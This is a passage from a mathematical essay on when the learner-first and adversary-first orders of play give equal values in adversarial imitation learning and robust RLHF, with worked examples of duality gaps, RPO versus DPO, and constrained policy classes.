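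Zahavy and colleagues also cover long-run averages, using the corresponding polytope. As the example with two absorbing choices showed, stationary policies may not reach all of it. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) reports that, under the condition Mannor and Tsitsiklis studied, stationary policies can produce every vertex and every point in the relative interior. They can therefore miss only points on the rest of the boundary. Since they reach every vertex, every linear goal has an optimal stationary policy. For other convex goals, there may be no best stationary policy.

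Changing how much each time step counts can cause similar trouble. Jarboui and Perchet want to give later steps more weight, because ordinary discounting makes behaviour in the distant future almost irrelevant to imitation. They state that the two orders remain equivalent if the extra weights are geometric, but not if they decay polynomially. But even geometric weights can make the set of occupancy measures for stationary policies non-convex. With their weights and the same discount factor $\gamma$ for both parts, step $t$ counts in proportion to $(t+1)\gamma^t$. Suppose $\gamma = 1/2$ and an agent can stay in its starting state or leave for good. Always staying gives totals of 4 for staying and 0 for leaving, and leaving at once gives 0 and 1. Their average is 2 and $1/2$. Only a stationary policy that stays with probability $4/5$ has totals in that ratio, but its totals are $20/9$ and $5/9$,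 so no stationary policy produces the average, although a learner that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two policies does.

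## What must hold of the rewards the adversary may choose?

The swap needs both players to choose from convex sets. In most cases so far, the adversary's set of rewards has been convex, such as all rewards between −1 and 1 or all weighted averages of known rewards. The set is not convex if the adversary is limited to five trained reward models or to the functions that one neural network can compute.

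Without an expert to compare against, the learner simply maximises its value under the worst reward in a class $\mathcal{R}$. Its guarantee when it commits first is now the max-min value, and the inequality between the two orders reads

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r) \;\le\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{\pi} J(\pi, r).$$

### Two rewards and their average

In a problem with one state, one step and two actions, $a$ and $b$, suppose the adversary can choose either the reward $(1,0)$, which gives 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, or $(0,1)$, which does the reverse. A learner that commits first and plays $a$ with probability $p$ expects $p$ under the first reward and $1-p$ under the second. Its best choice is $p = 1/2$, which guarantees an expected reward of $1/2$. If the adversary commits first, the learner plays the rewarded action and gets 1. The duality gap is therefore $1/2$, even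 though the learner can randomise freely.

Now let the adversary use any weighted average $(w, 1-w)$. If it commits to $w = 1/2$, every policy is worth $1/2$, so both values are $1/2$.

Letting the adversary choose weighted averages of rewards doesn't lower the value that a learner can guarantee by committing first, because a policy's value under an average is at least its value under the worst reward in it. Averaging can help an adversary that commits first. The best achievable value, $V^*(r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, r)$, is convex in $r$, since under an average of two rewards the learner must use one policy for both instead of the best policy for each. If the learner can use every policy and the set of rewards is finite, the duality gap is therefore the lowest $V^*$ in the set minus the lowest $V^*$ among averages of its rewards.

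This applies to an ensemble of reward models, a common safeguard against errors in any single model. Suppose there are $k$ actions and $k$ models, each of which rewards a different action. A learner that commits to a policy first can guarantee only $1/k$, but it gets 1 if it knows the adversary's model before choosing, so the gap is $1 - 1/k$ and grows with the ensemble. Training one policy per model and keeping the policy whose own model gives the lowest score would solve the wrong problem, the one in which the adversary commits first. In the two-action case it returns "always $a$" or "always $b$", each worth 0 under the other model. Letting the adversary choose weights on the models closes the gap, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

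Another way to use an ensemble is to give each action the lowest score any model assigns it. This game is harsher because the adversary can pick a different model for each action. In the example, the adversary can now also choose the reward $(0,0)$.

| Rewards the adversary may choose | Learner commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $1/2$ | $1$ |
| All weighted averages of the two | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
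| $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The set in the last row is not convex, but the two values are equal. One of its rewards is at least as low as the others for every action, so the adversary would pick it whatever the learner did. Both actions score 0 under that reward, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer either one.

### When the payoff is not linear in the reward

Averaging the rewards closes the gap only because value is linear in the reward. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, set a learner against a set of candidate rewards but score it by regret, the best achievable value under the reward minus the learner's value:

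$$\text{Regret}(\pi, r) = V^*(r) - J(\pi, r).$$

The learner minimises the largest regret over a set of rewards because the single reward inferred from an expert may be wrong for the task. In the paper's example, a policy has to visit each of two states with probability at least one half. The reward function that best explains the demonstrations rewards visits to only one of them, and its optimal policy reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. Minimising the largest regret over a wide enough set of plausible rewards gives a policy that succeeds.

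The minimax theorem requires a payoff that is concave in the maximising adversary's choice, but regret is convex in the reward because $V^*$ is. Suppose the adversary may choose only the rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A learner that commits first can hold its regret to $1/2$. If the adversary commits first, the learner replies with an optimal policy and has no regret. Letting the adversary also choose averages of the two rewards changes neither value, because regret is convex in the reward and every average has an optimal policy.

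The gap closes if the adversary can draw one of the two rewards at random after the learner has moved. Regret is then measured against the best policy for the drawn reward, which is worth 1, while any policy the learner picks is worth $1/2$ on average, so both values become $1/2$. Drawing a reward at random is equivalent to using the average reward for ordinary value, but not for regret.

### A worst-case reward that fits human preferences

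Language models are the main practical case of a learner facing an uncertain reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is unreliable for responses unlike those in its training data, so optimising against it can raise the score while making the responses worse. This is called overoptimisation.

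Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, treat this as a game. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The adversary picks a reward that explains the human choices but gives the policy as little as possible. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The preference loss is

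$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

taken over the data, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The learner then solves $\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \phi(\pi, r)$ with

$$\phi(\pi, r) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big] + \mathcal{L}(r).$$

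Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from a fixed baseline policy, which is included because comparisons give information only about differences between rewards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weights $\eta$ and $\beta$ are positive.

If the data contain little information about a response, the adversary can give it a low reward without fitting the data any worse. A policy that relies on such responses gets a low payoff, so the learner prefers responses that the data support.

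Liu and colleagues prove that this policy's true expected reward is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the expected reward of any policy the data cover well, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. They prove this for the problem in which the policy comes first, which is hard to solve because every candidate policy has its own worst reward. Their algorithm starts from the problem in which the reward comes first, so the guarantee applies to it only if swapping the order is valid.

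### The equivalence theorem

Their theorem assumes that the reward class is compact and that the payoff is convex-like on it, as in Fan's theorem. Here this means that for any rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and any weight $\alpha$, the class contains a single $r_3$ with

$$\phi(\pi, r_3) \le \alpha\, \phi(\pi, r_1) + (1-\alpha)\, \phi(\pi, r_2) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

A convex class always satisfies this condition. The reward enters $\phi$ through linear terms and the convex preference loss, so the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ can serve as $r_3$.

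Let $\hat{r}$ be the adversary's best choice when it commits first. By the theorem, the learner's best reply to $\hat{r}$ also solves the original problem, in which the policy is chosen first. The proof follows the same steps as Ho and Ermon's. Fan's theorem implies that the two orders of play have equal values, and the KL term makes the best reply unique.

After the swap, the inner problem has an explicit solution. For a fixed reward, the best policy is

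$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, averaged over prompts. Substituting this leaves a problem in the reward alone:

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[ -r(x,y') + \beta \log Z_r(x) \big] + \mathcal{L}(r).$$

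Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_r(x).$$

The term with $Z_r$ cancels in the expectation. It also cancels in the preference loss, which compares two responses to the same prompt. Dropping a constant, what remains is a loss for the policy:

$$\eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log \pi(y' \mid x) \big] + \mathcal{L}\Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \Big).$$

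The first term is an imitation loss, which raises the probability of the baseline's responses. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline and call the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The imitation loss adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the probabilities of those responses.

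### Three responses and an unbounded reward

To show what the imitation term does, Liu and colleagues use one prompt with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain a single comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss is then

$$\log\Big(1 + \big(\pi(b)/\pi(a)\big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

which is lowest when $\pi(b) = 0$, whatever the split between $a$ and $c$. Playing $a$ and $c$ half the time each is therefore optimal, although $c$ is the worst response. Adding $-\log \pi(a)$ leaves only one solution, which is always to play $a$.

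That solution never plays $b$ or $c$, so by the formula above, the corresponding rewards for $b$ and $c$ are infinitely far below the reward for $a$. No compact class contains such a reward, so the equivalence theorem does not apply to the example used to illustrate it.

The two values still agree. If the learner commits first and gives $b$ or $c$ any probability, the adversary can lower that response's reward without limit, so the learner must play $a$. Its payoff then approaches $\eta\beta \log 0.45$, about $-0.8\,\eta\beta$, as the adversary drives the preference loss towards zero. If the adversary commits first, it can approach the same value but never reach it, as with the deterministic expert and the entropy bonus.

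With finitely many responses, an unbounded reward class causes no duality gap as long as it is convex, because the set of policies is compact. But an optimal reward $\hat{r}$ may not exist. In that case, training pushes the rewards ever further apart, and the policy approaches the solution without reaching it.

If rewards are limited to between 0 and $R$, the adversary again has a best choice, which is to assign $R$ to $a$ and 0 to the other actions. The learner then plays $a$ 69% of the time when $R = \beta$ and 99.2% of the time when $R = 5\beta$.

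The bound also affects the statistical guarantee, whose error grows with $(1 + e^R)^2$. This factor is about 14 for $R = 1$, 22,000 for $R = 5$ and 485 million for $R = 10$. When two responses have very different rewards, people choose the better one almost every time, so the comparisons give little information about the size of the difference.

### Neural networks as reward classes

Sets of neural networks fail both requirements unless someone restricts them. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, fix the size of a network and study all the functions it can compute as its weights vary. They prove that this set is not convex for any activation function in common use. (The activation function is the non-linear step applied at each unit.)

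Their proof counts linearly independent functions. A function is a centre of a set if the line segment from it to any other function in the set stays in the set. The set of functions that a network with $m$ weights can represent has at most $m$ linearly independent centres. If that set were convex, every function in it would be a centre, so it would contain at most $m$ linearly independent functions. But shifting a network's input gives another network of the same size, and unless the activation function is a polynomial, these shifts yield infinitely many linearly independent functions, so the set isn't convex. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) identifies constant functions as centres. An adversary with a neural reward class can therefore always flatten a reward towards a constant, but it generally can't average two rewards.

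The smallest possible network is enough to open a gap in Liu and colleagues' game. Suppose there is one prompt, and the three responses are the numbers −1, 0 and 1. The reward model has one hidden unit,

$$r(y) = u \max(0, wy + v) + c,$$

with rewards limited to between 0 and 5. In the data, −1 beats 0 once and 1 beats 0 once. The baseline plays −1 and 1 half the time each, $\eta = 0.1$, and there is no KL term. One hidden unit can only produce rewards that never fall or never rise from −1 to 1, so it cannot place both outer responses above the middle one. Two units can produce any three rewards.

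| Reward model | Learner commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | $0.350$ | $0.509$ |
| Two hidden units | $0.007$ | $0.007$ |

With one unit, a learner that commits first plays −1 and 1 equally often. An adversary that commits first fits one of the two comparisons and ignores the other. The learner's best reply is then to play the same outer response every time, which has a worst-case payoff of 0.100, compared with 0.350 when the learner commits first. Solving the swapped problem therefore gives a much worse policy, even though the class is compact.

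The second unit helps because two networks placed side by side can compute the average of their outputs. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) use this idea to prove an approximate minimax theorem in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. They study games whose payoff is non-convex in the networks' weights but linear in the functions the networks compute. Such a game has an equilibrium when the players can choose from the convex hull of those functions. A mixture of relatively few networks comes close to this equilibrium, and one larger network can represent the mixture. Because the proof needs the larger network, the theorem does not show that the values are equal for networks of a fixed size.

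Compactness is easier to arrange. Petersen and colleagues show that the functions form a compact set if the weights are bounded. Without a bound, the set usually lacks some of its limit points. For instance, a network with a continuous activation function can approximate, but not equal, a reward that drops abruptly to zero once a response exceeds a length limit. If the adversary's best reward is one of these missing points, the network's weights must grow without bound as it approaches that reward.

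### Is the assumption credible for real models?

A reward model that trains only a final linear layer on fixed features, with bounded weights, satisfies the convex-like condition exactly. Liu and colleagues mention linear classes as a special case and add classes of Lipschitz continuous functions, whose outputs change at a limited rate as the input changes. The set of all functions that respect a given rate limit is convex, but the networks that respect it are only part of that set and need not form a convex set.

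RPO has no separate reward model, so its reward class consists of the rewards $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that language models of the given size can express. The average of two such rewards corresponds to a policy whose probability for each response is proportional to the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities. There is no reason to expect a network of the same size to represent that policy exactly.

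The condition is weaker than convexity, however. Once every reward is shifted so that the baseline's expected reward is zero, $r_3$ may exceed the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ if it fits the data better. The largest excess over all responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts, can be as much as the improvement in the preference loss divided by $\eta$. Liu and colleagues use $\eta = 0.005$, so an improvement of 0.01 allows this average to reach 2. But if $r_1$ and $r_2$ already fit the data as well as any reward in the class, $r_3$ cannot improve the fit, and this average cannot exceed zero. Such rewards can still disagree about responses missing from the data, which the method is meant to guard against.

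The duality gap is small if the reward class is nearly convex. Suppose every weighted average of rewards in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the class. Replacing the average with that reward changes any difference between two rewards by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the preference loss by no more than that. The duality gap is then at most $2(1+\eta)\varepsilon$. Petersen and colleagues prove that no finite $\varepsilon$ works for networks with unrestricted weights, for all the most widely used activation functions. This is because multiplying two rewards by 100 also multiplies the distance from their average to the class by 100. With bounded rewards, $\varepsilon$ is finite and should shrink as the network grows.

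A small gap does not guarantee a similar policy, though. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the best policy to commit to and $\delta$ the duality gap. Under $\hat{r}$, any policy's payoff falls short of the best reply's by exactly $\eta\beta$ times its average KL divergence from the best reply, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_{\hat{r}})\big] \le \frac{\delta}{\eta\beta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a gap of 0.0001 would still allow a divergence of up to 2, which is large. The actual divergence may be smaller, but approximate convexity gives little assurance at the settings people use.

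Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, use a similar game with a weighted entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They adopt Liu and colleagues' assumption but word it differently: for any $r_1$, $r_2$, $\alpha$ and policy $\pi$, some $r_3$ must satisfy the inequality. Read literally, this lets $r_3$ depend on the policy. Every reward class would then qualify, including the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for which the swap fails, because $r_3$ could be whichever of $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives that policy the lower payoff. Fan's theorem, which their proof cites, requires the same $r_3$ to work for every policy, so the intended assumption is presumably the same as Liu and colleagues'.

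Their reduction to a single loss has a further gap when the entropy weights differ between responses, as they do with the recommended weight of one over the response length. The swapped objective then includes $\eta\beta$ times the average weight of the responses the policy produces. They drop this term as a constant, but it changes with the policy unless all weights are equal.

Two papers from 2026 avoid the difficulty by using convex reward classes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use bounded linear combinations of known features. In their analysis of self-play, Li, Zhang and colleagues let the reward for each response vary freely.

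### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues used both DPO and RPO to train two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one Mistral and one Gemma. They trained the Mistral model on comparisons for about 60,000 prompts and the Gemma model on a smaller mixture of datasets. Both methods used the same settings except for the imitation term. GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
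|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10 | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each comparison used 150 examples, so the sampling error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. The difference was clearer during training, when DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses and RPO kept it notably higher. An imitation loss has this effect whether or not the swap is valid. Testing the equivalence would require solving the policy-first problem separately and comparing the two policies.

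Rashidinejad and Tian found less benefit when they added the imitation loss to DPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0, the combination scored 0.2, 1.0 and 3.4 percentage points below DPO alone in three of four settings, and 1.8 points above it in the fourth. Their own method, which also adjusts the preference labels during training, beat DPO in all four settings by 4.5 to 13 points.

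They also construct a case in which the imitation loss cannot help. Three responses have true rewards 0, 0 and 1, and the starting model already plays the good one with probability 0.58, the maximum their policy class allows. Nearly all the comparisons are between the two responses with reward 0. The good response appears in only one comparison and loses it by chance, which happens 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. DPO lowers its probability because it lost, and the imitation loss lowers it because it is never the preferred response. For any weight on the imitation loss, the trained policy plays all three responses equally, and its value falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

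Each response has its own parameter, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so the reward class is convex and compact, the equivalence theorem applies, and the swap is valid. The policy is poor because it is guaranteed to perform well only relative to policies that the data cover well, and a single comparison barely covers the good response.

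## What happens when the learner cannot use every policy?

A learner can rarely use every policy. Two rooms may look alike through a robot's camera, and a policy is usually a neural network of fixed size. Such limits remove points from the polytope of occupancy measures. If the remaining set is not convex, the order of play can matter even when the reward class is convex and the learner randomises freely at every step.

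### Two states that look the same

Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$ and acts twice. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$, where both actions are available again, and $b$ leads to an end state with only one action. The agent cannot tell $s_0$ from $s_1$ and has no memory, so it plays $a$ with the same probability $p$ in both. The table gives the probability of each state-action pair.

| | $(s_0,a)$ | $(s_0,b)$ | $(s_1,a)$ | $(s_1,b)$ | End |
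|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any $p$ | $p$ | $1-p$ | $p^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | $1-p$ |
| $p = 0$ | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| $p = 1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Average of these two | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $0$ | $1/2$ |
| $p = 1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/4$ | $1/4$ | $1/2$ |

Because the measure contains both $p$ and $p^2$, the occupancy set is a curve. The average of its two ends is not on the curve, since matching the first entry requires $p = 1/2$, which makes the third entry $1/4$, and that does not match the average.

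Suppose the expert's data are that average and the adversary can choose any rewards between −1 and 1. If the learner commits first, it minimises the sum of absolute differences between its occupancy measure and the data. This sum is $2 - 2p - 2p^2$ for $p$ up to $1/2$, where it reaches $1/2$, and it rises for larger $p$, so the min-max value is $1/2$. If the adversary commits first, either $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ does at least as well as the data, because the data are the average of the two, so the max-min value is 0. The duality gap is therefore $1/2$ even though the learner already randomises, which closed the gap in the earlier one-state game.

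With full information, the learner could normalise the average measure to get a single policy. That policy plays $a$ with probability $1/2$ in $s_0$ and probability $1$ in $s_1$, which this agent can't do. The agent could match the data by tossing a coin at the start and following $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, but it would have to remember the result of the toss. One bit of memory recording whether it has already acted would also be enough, because the agent could then choose the two probabilities separately.

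Game theorists call this imperfect recall. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) states that players who never forget can achieve as much by randomising at each step as by drawing a complete plan at random. For players who forget, the two methods can give different results. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out where the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. The game is worth 1 to the shooter if the goalkeeper commits first and 0 if the shooter does. A shooter who could draw "left twice" or "right twice" at random could guarantee an expected payoff of 1 in either order.

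There is probably no fast general test for such gaps. Tewolde and colleagues prove that distinguishing a gap of zero from a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ is complete for $\Sigma_2^{\mathsf P}$, a complexity class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

### Which limits keep the set convex?

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, work out the shape of the occupancy set for agents that see only an observation of the state. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) Their method also explains the two-step example. The agent must play $a$ equally often in both states, so

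$$\frac{\mu(s_0,a)}{\mu(s_0)} = \frac{\mu(s_1,a)}{\mu(s_1)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mu(s_0,a)\,\mu(s_1,b) = \mu(s_0,b)\,\mu(s_1,a).$$

This condition is linear in the policy but quadratic in the occupancy measure. Both ends of the curve satisfy it, but their average does not, because the left side is 0 and the right side is $1/4$. In general, a linear constraint that links the policy's behaviour in $k$ states becomes a polynomial constraint of degree $k$ on occupancies.

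A constraint on a single state has degree one, so the two orders of play still have equal values, though the learner may no longer be able to match the expert. If a robot must play $b$ at least 10% of the time in state $s$, for instance to keep exploring, its occupancies satisfy $\mu(s,b) \ge 0.1\,\mu(s)$. This linear inequality cuts off part of the polytope, and the rest is still a polytope. Partial observability never gives constraints of this kind unless the observations are as good as seeing the state.

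If two policies differ in only one state, gradually changing one into the other moves the occupancy measure along a straight line, though not at constant speed. If they differ in $k$ states, the occupancy measure follows a curve whose coordinates are ratios of polynomials of degree at most $k$.

Finding the best reply to a fixed reward also becomes harder. If the only reward in the two-step example is 1 for playing $b$ in $s_1$, the value is $p(1-p)$. The best policy plays $a$ half the time and has value $1/4$, while both deterministic policies have value 0. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that some optimal memoryless policy needs only limited randomness. According to a bound that Müller and Montúfar cite, after each observation the policy needs to mix at most as many actions as there are states that could have produced that observation.

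Finding this policy is NP-hard in general, and local search can get stuck. Müller and Montúfar give examples of agents that observe nothing, where the value has strict local maxima at "always $a$" and "always $b$" and several critical points between them. So with a restricted policy class, swapping the order may change the value and may not make the problem easier.

### Parameters and small networks

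A non-convex parameterisation does not by itself cause a gap. Most learning algorithms adjust parameters $\theta$ instead of probabilities. A tabular softmax policy has one parameter for every state-action pair:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(s,a')}}.$$

With two actions, only the difference between their parameters matters. The policy plays $a$ 50% of the time when the difference is 0 and 98% of the time when it is 4. At the midpoint, 2, it plays $a$ 88% of the time, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%. Value is therefore not linear in the parameters, even for a single decision. A difference of about 1.05 gives 74%, though, and in general every policy that gives all actions positive probability corresponds to some choice of parameters.

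If every state is reachable, the occupancy measures of these policies fill the interior of the polytope. Every other point of the polytope is a limit of such measures, and the payoff is continuous, so the min-max and max-min values are the same as for the whole polytope, with infimum in place of min where necessary. The parameterization affects these values only through the set of occupancy measures the learner can reach. The only loss is that the learner would need infinite parameter values to imitate a deterministic expert exactly.

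The set of occupancy measures that a small network can produce may be far from convex. Suppose an agent starts in state 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and acts once. Its policy is a single logistic unit, which plays $a$ in state $x$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(wx+v)})$. One expert plays $a$ in states 0 and 1 and $b$ in state 2, and another plays $a$ in states 1 and 2 and $b$ in state 0. The unit can imitate either expert as closely as desired. In their pooled data, $a$ appears half the time in states 0 and 2 and always in state 1. The unit cannot come close to this, because playing $a$ half the time in both states 0 and 2 requires $w = v = 0$, and it then plays $a$ half the time in state 1 too. The min-max value is $1/3$ and the max-min value is 0.

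*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) uses a precise condition under which any non-convexity in a function comes only from the choice of variables. A function $f(x)$ has hidden convexity if $f(x) = H(c(x))$, where $H$ is a convex function, $c$ maps the original variables onto a convex set, and $c$ has an inverse that does not change too fast. In reinforcement learning, $x$ is the policy and $c(x)$ is its occupancy measure.

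Hidden convexity rules out bad local optima. If a better policy exists, the straight line from the current occupancy measure to that policy's occupancy measure stays inside the set, and a small step along it improves the objective. The inverse of $c$ turns this step into a small change of policy. For the agent that confuses $s_0$ and $s_1$, the line leaves the set immediately, so the argument fails.

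Kalogiannis and colleagues treat the action probabilities as the variables. Softmax parameters do not meet their condition, because a tiny change to a nearly deterministic policy can require a huge change in the parameters. The values of the game still agree, but proofs of fast convergence need other arguments.

### When the expert is outside the class

Often, none of the policies available to a learner matches the expert's. A car's software may not recognise a traffic officer's hand gestures, which a human driver understands, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this setting misspecified and studies how well a learner can do in it.

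They assume that the policy and reward classes are compact and convex, and cite Sion's theorem to show that the imitation game has an equilibrium. These assumptions aren't enough. In the two-step example, the policies $p \in [0,1]$ also form a compact convex set, but the game has a gap of $1/2$. The convexity has to hold for the set of occupancy measures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) makes the same convexity assumption, but also assumes that the learner can use the expert's policy. Both values are then 0 whatever the shape of the occupancy set, so the mistake matters only when the learner cannot use the expert's policy.

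A single expert that can tell $s_0$ from $s_1$ could have produced the data in the two-step example, so it would be wrong to conclude from the reward-first value of 0 that the learner can match this expert.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not depend on swapping the order. For a finite class of policies with known occupancy measures, their method compares each policy with the data under the test function that separates them most. With high probability, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

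$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\hat\pi, r) \;\le\; 3 \min_{\pi} \sum_{s,a} \big|\mu^{\pi}(s,a) - \mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big| + \text{sampling error}$$

for the true reward $r$. By the distance formula, the first term is three times the min-max value for rewards between −1 and 1. The sampling error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, but no amount of data removes the first term.

That method is too slow for large problems, so the paper also studies a faster one that Swamy and colleagues introduced. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning repeatedly trains a policy from the starting state, and in the worst case the number of interactions grows exponentially with the horizon. The faster method starts the learner in states from the expert's demonstrations. The learner no longer has to discover those states, so the number of interactions grows only polynomially.

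Some of these starting points are useless to a misspecified learner. For example, a robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states that the learner's best available policy might visit, taken from other data such as imperfect robot demonstrations. On simulated control and locomotion tasks, the learner did better when the extra data covered more of those states.

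### Low regret on both sides

Equality of the max-min and min-max values does not provide a method for finding a good policy. In practice, training alternates between the adversary adjusting the reward and the learner adjusting its policy. The conditions under which this works follow from a standard argument.

Suppose the players choose $(\mu_1, r_1), \dots, (\mu_K, r_K)$ over $K$ rounds, where $F(\mu, r)$ is the imitation payoff for a learner with occupancy measure $\mu$. A player's regret is how much better it could have done with the best single choice in hindsight:

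$$R_{\text{learner}} = \sum_{k} F(\mu_k, r_k) - \min_{\mu} \sum_{k} F(\mu, r_k), \qquad R_{\text{adversary}} = \max_{r} \sum_{k} F(\mu_k, r) - \sum_{k} F(\mu_k, r_k).$$

When we add the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of their choices. Since $F$ is linear in each argument, dividing by $K$ gives

$$\max_{r} F(\bar\mu, r) - \min_{\mu} F(\mu, \bar r) = \frac{R_{\text{learner}} + R_{\text{adversary}}}{K}.$$

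The first term on the left is at least the min-max value, and the second is at most the max-min value. If both regrets grow more slowly than $K$, the right side goes to zero, so neither player can gain much by deviating from $(\bar\mu, \bar r)$. Simple algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ on any compact convex set, so this argument also proves the minimax theorem for the imitation game. The proof requires convex sets because otherwise $\bar\mu$ or $\bar r$ may not be an allowed choice.

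A player that sees the other's move before replying can play a best reply in every round, so its regret is never positive. Swamy and colleagues classify algorithms by which player does this. In the dual type, which is more common, the adversary uses a low-regret method and the learner finds its best reply by solving a full reinforcement learning problem each round. In the primal type, the roles are reversed.

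Chen and colleagues use the same split to analyse imitation from reused data. They let the adversary compare the expert with a mixture of recent policies, whereas it would normally need fresh trajectories from the current policy before each update. If the policy changes slowly and the number of policies in the mixture grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, the average regret still goes to zero.

### From an average to a single policy

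The guarantee is for the average occupancy measure $\bar\mu$, which the learner still has to turn into behaviour. If the learner can use every policy, it can normalise $\bar\mu$ over actions, as before, to get a single policy.

A restricted learner may be unable to play that policy, as in the two-step example. Averaging the weights of several networks does not help either, since it generally doesn't average their occupancies. The learner can instead store all $K$ policies and draw one at the start of each episode, as Syed and Schapire's learner does.

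Many implementations return a single policy from training, such as the last one or the one with the lowest validation error. For any fixed reward, at least one of the stored policies does as well as the average. However, that policy may differ from one reward to another, and the learner doesn't know the true reward. As in the earlier example of a learner that switches between two actions, the average can match the expert even when no single policy does.

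Normalising can also fail if the restricted class consists of candidate measures that need not satisfy the flow constraints. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, study a game where one player picks such a measure and the other picks a value function that penalises violations of the constraints. Even if both classes contain the optimal choice, a saddle point can give a bad policy. Suppose the second player's class contains only the optimal value function. That player then can't penalise a measure that puts all its mass on a good action in some later state and none on the starting state. This measure can be part of a saddle point, but the policy extracted from it acts at random in the starting state, which is the usual convention for states with no occupancy. Hong and Tewari rule this out by requiring the second player's class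 to contain the value function of every policy.

### Why gradient steps can go in circles

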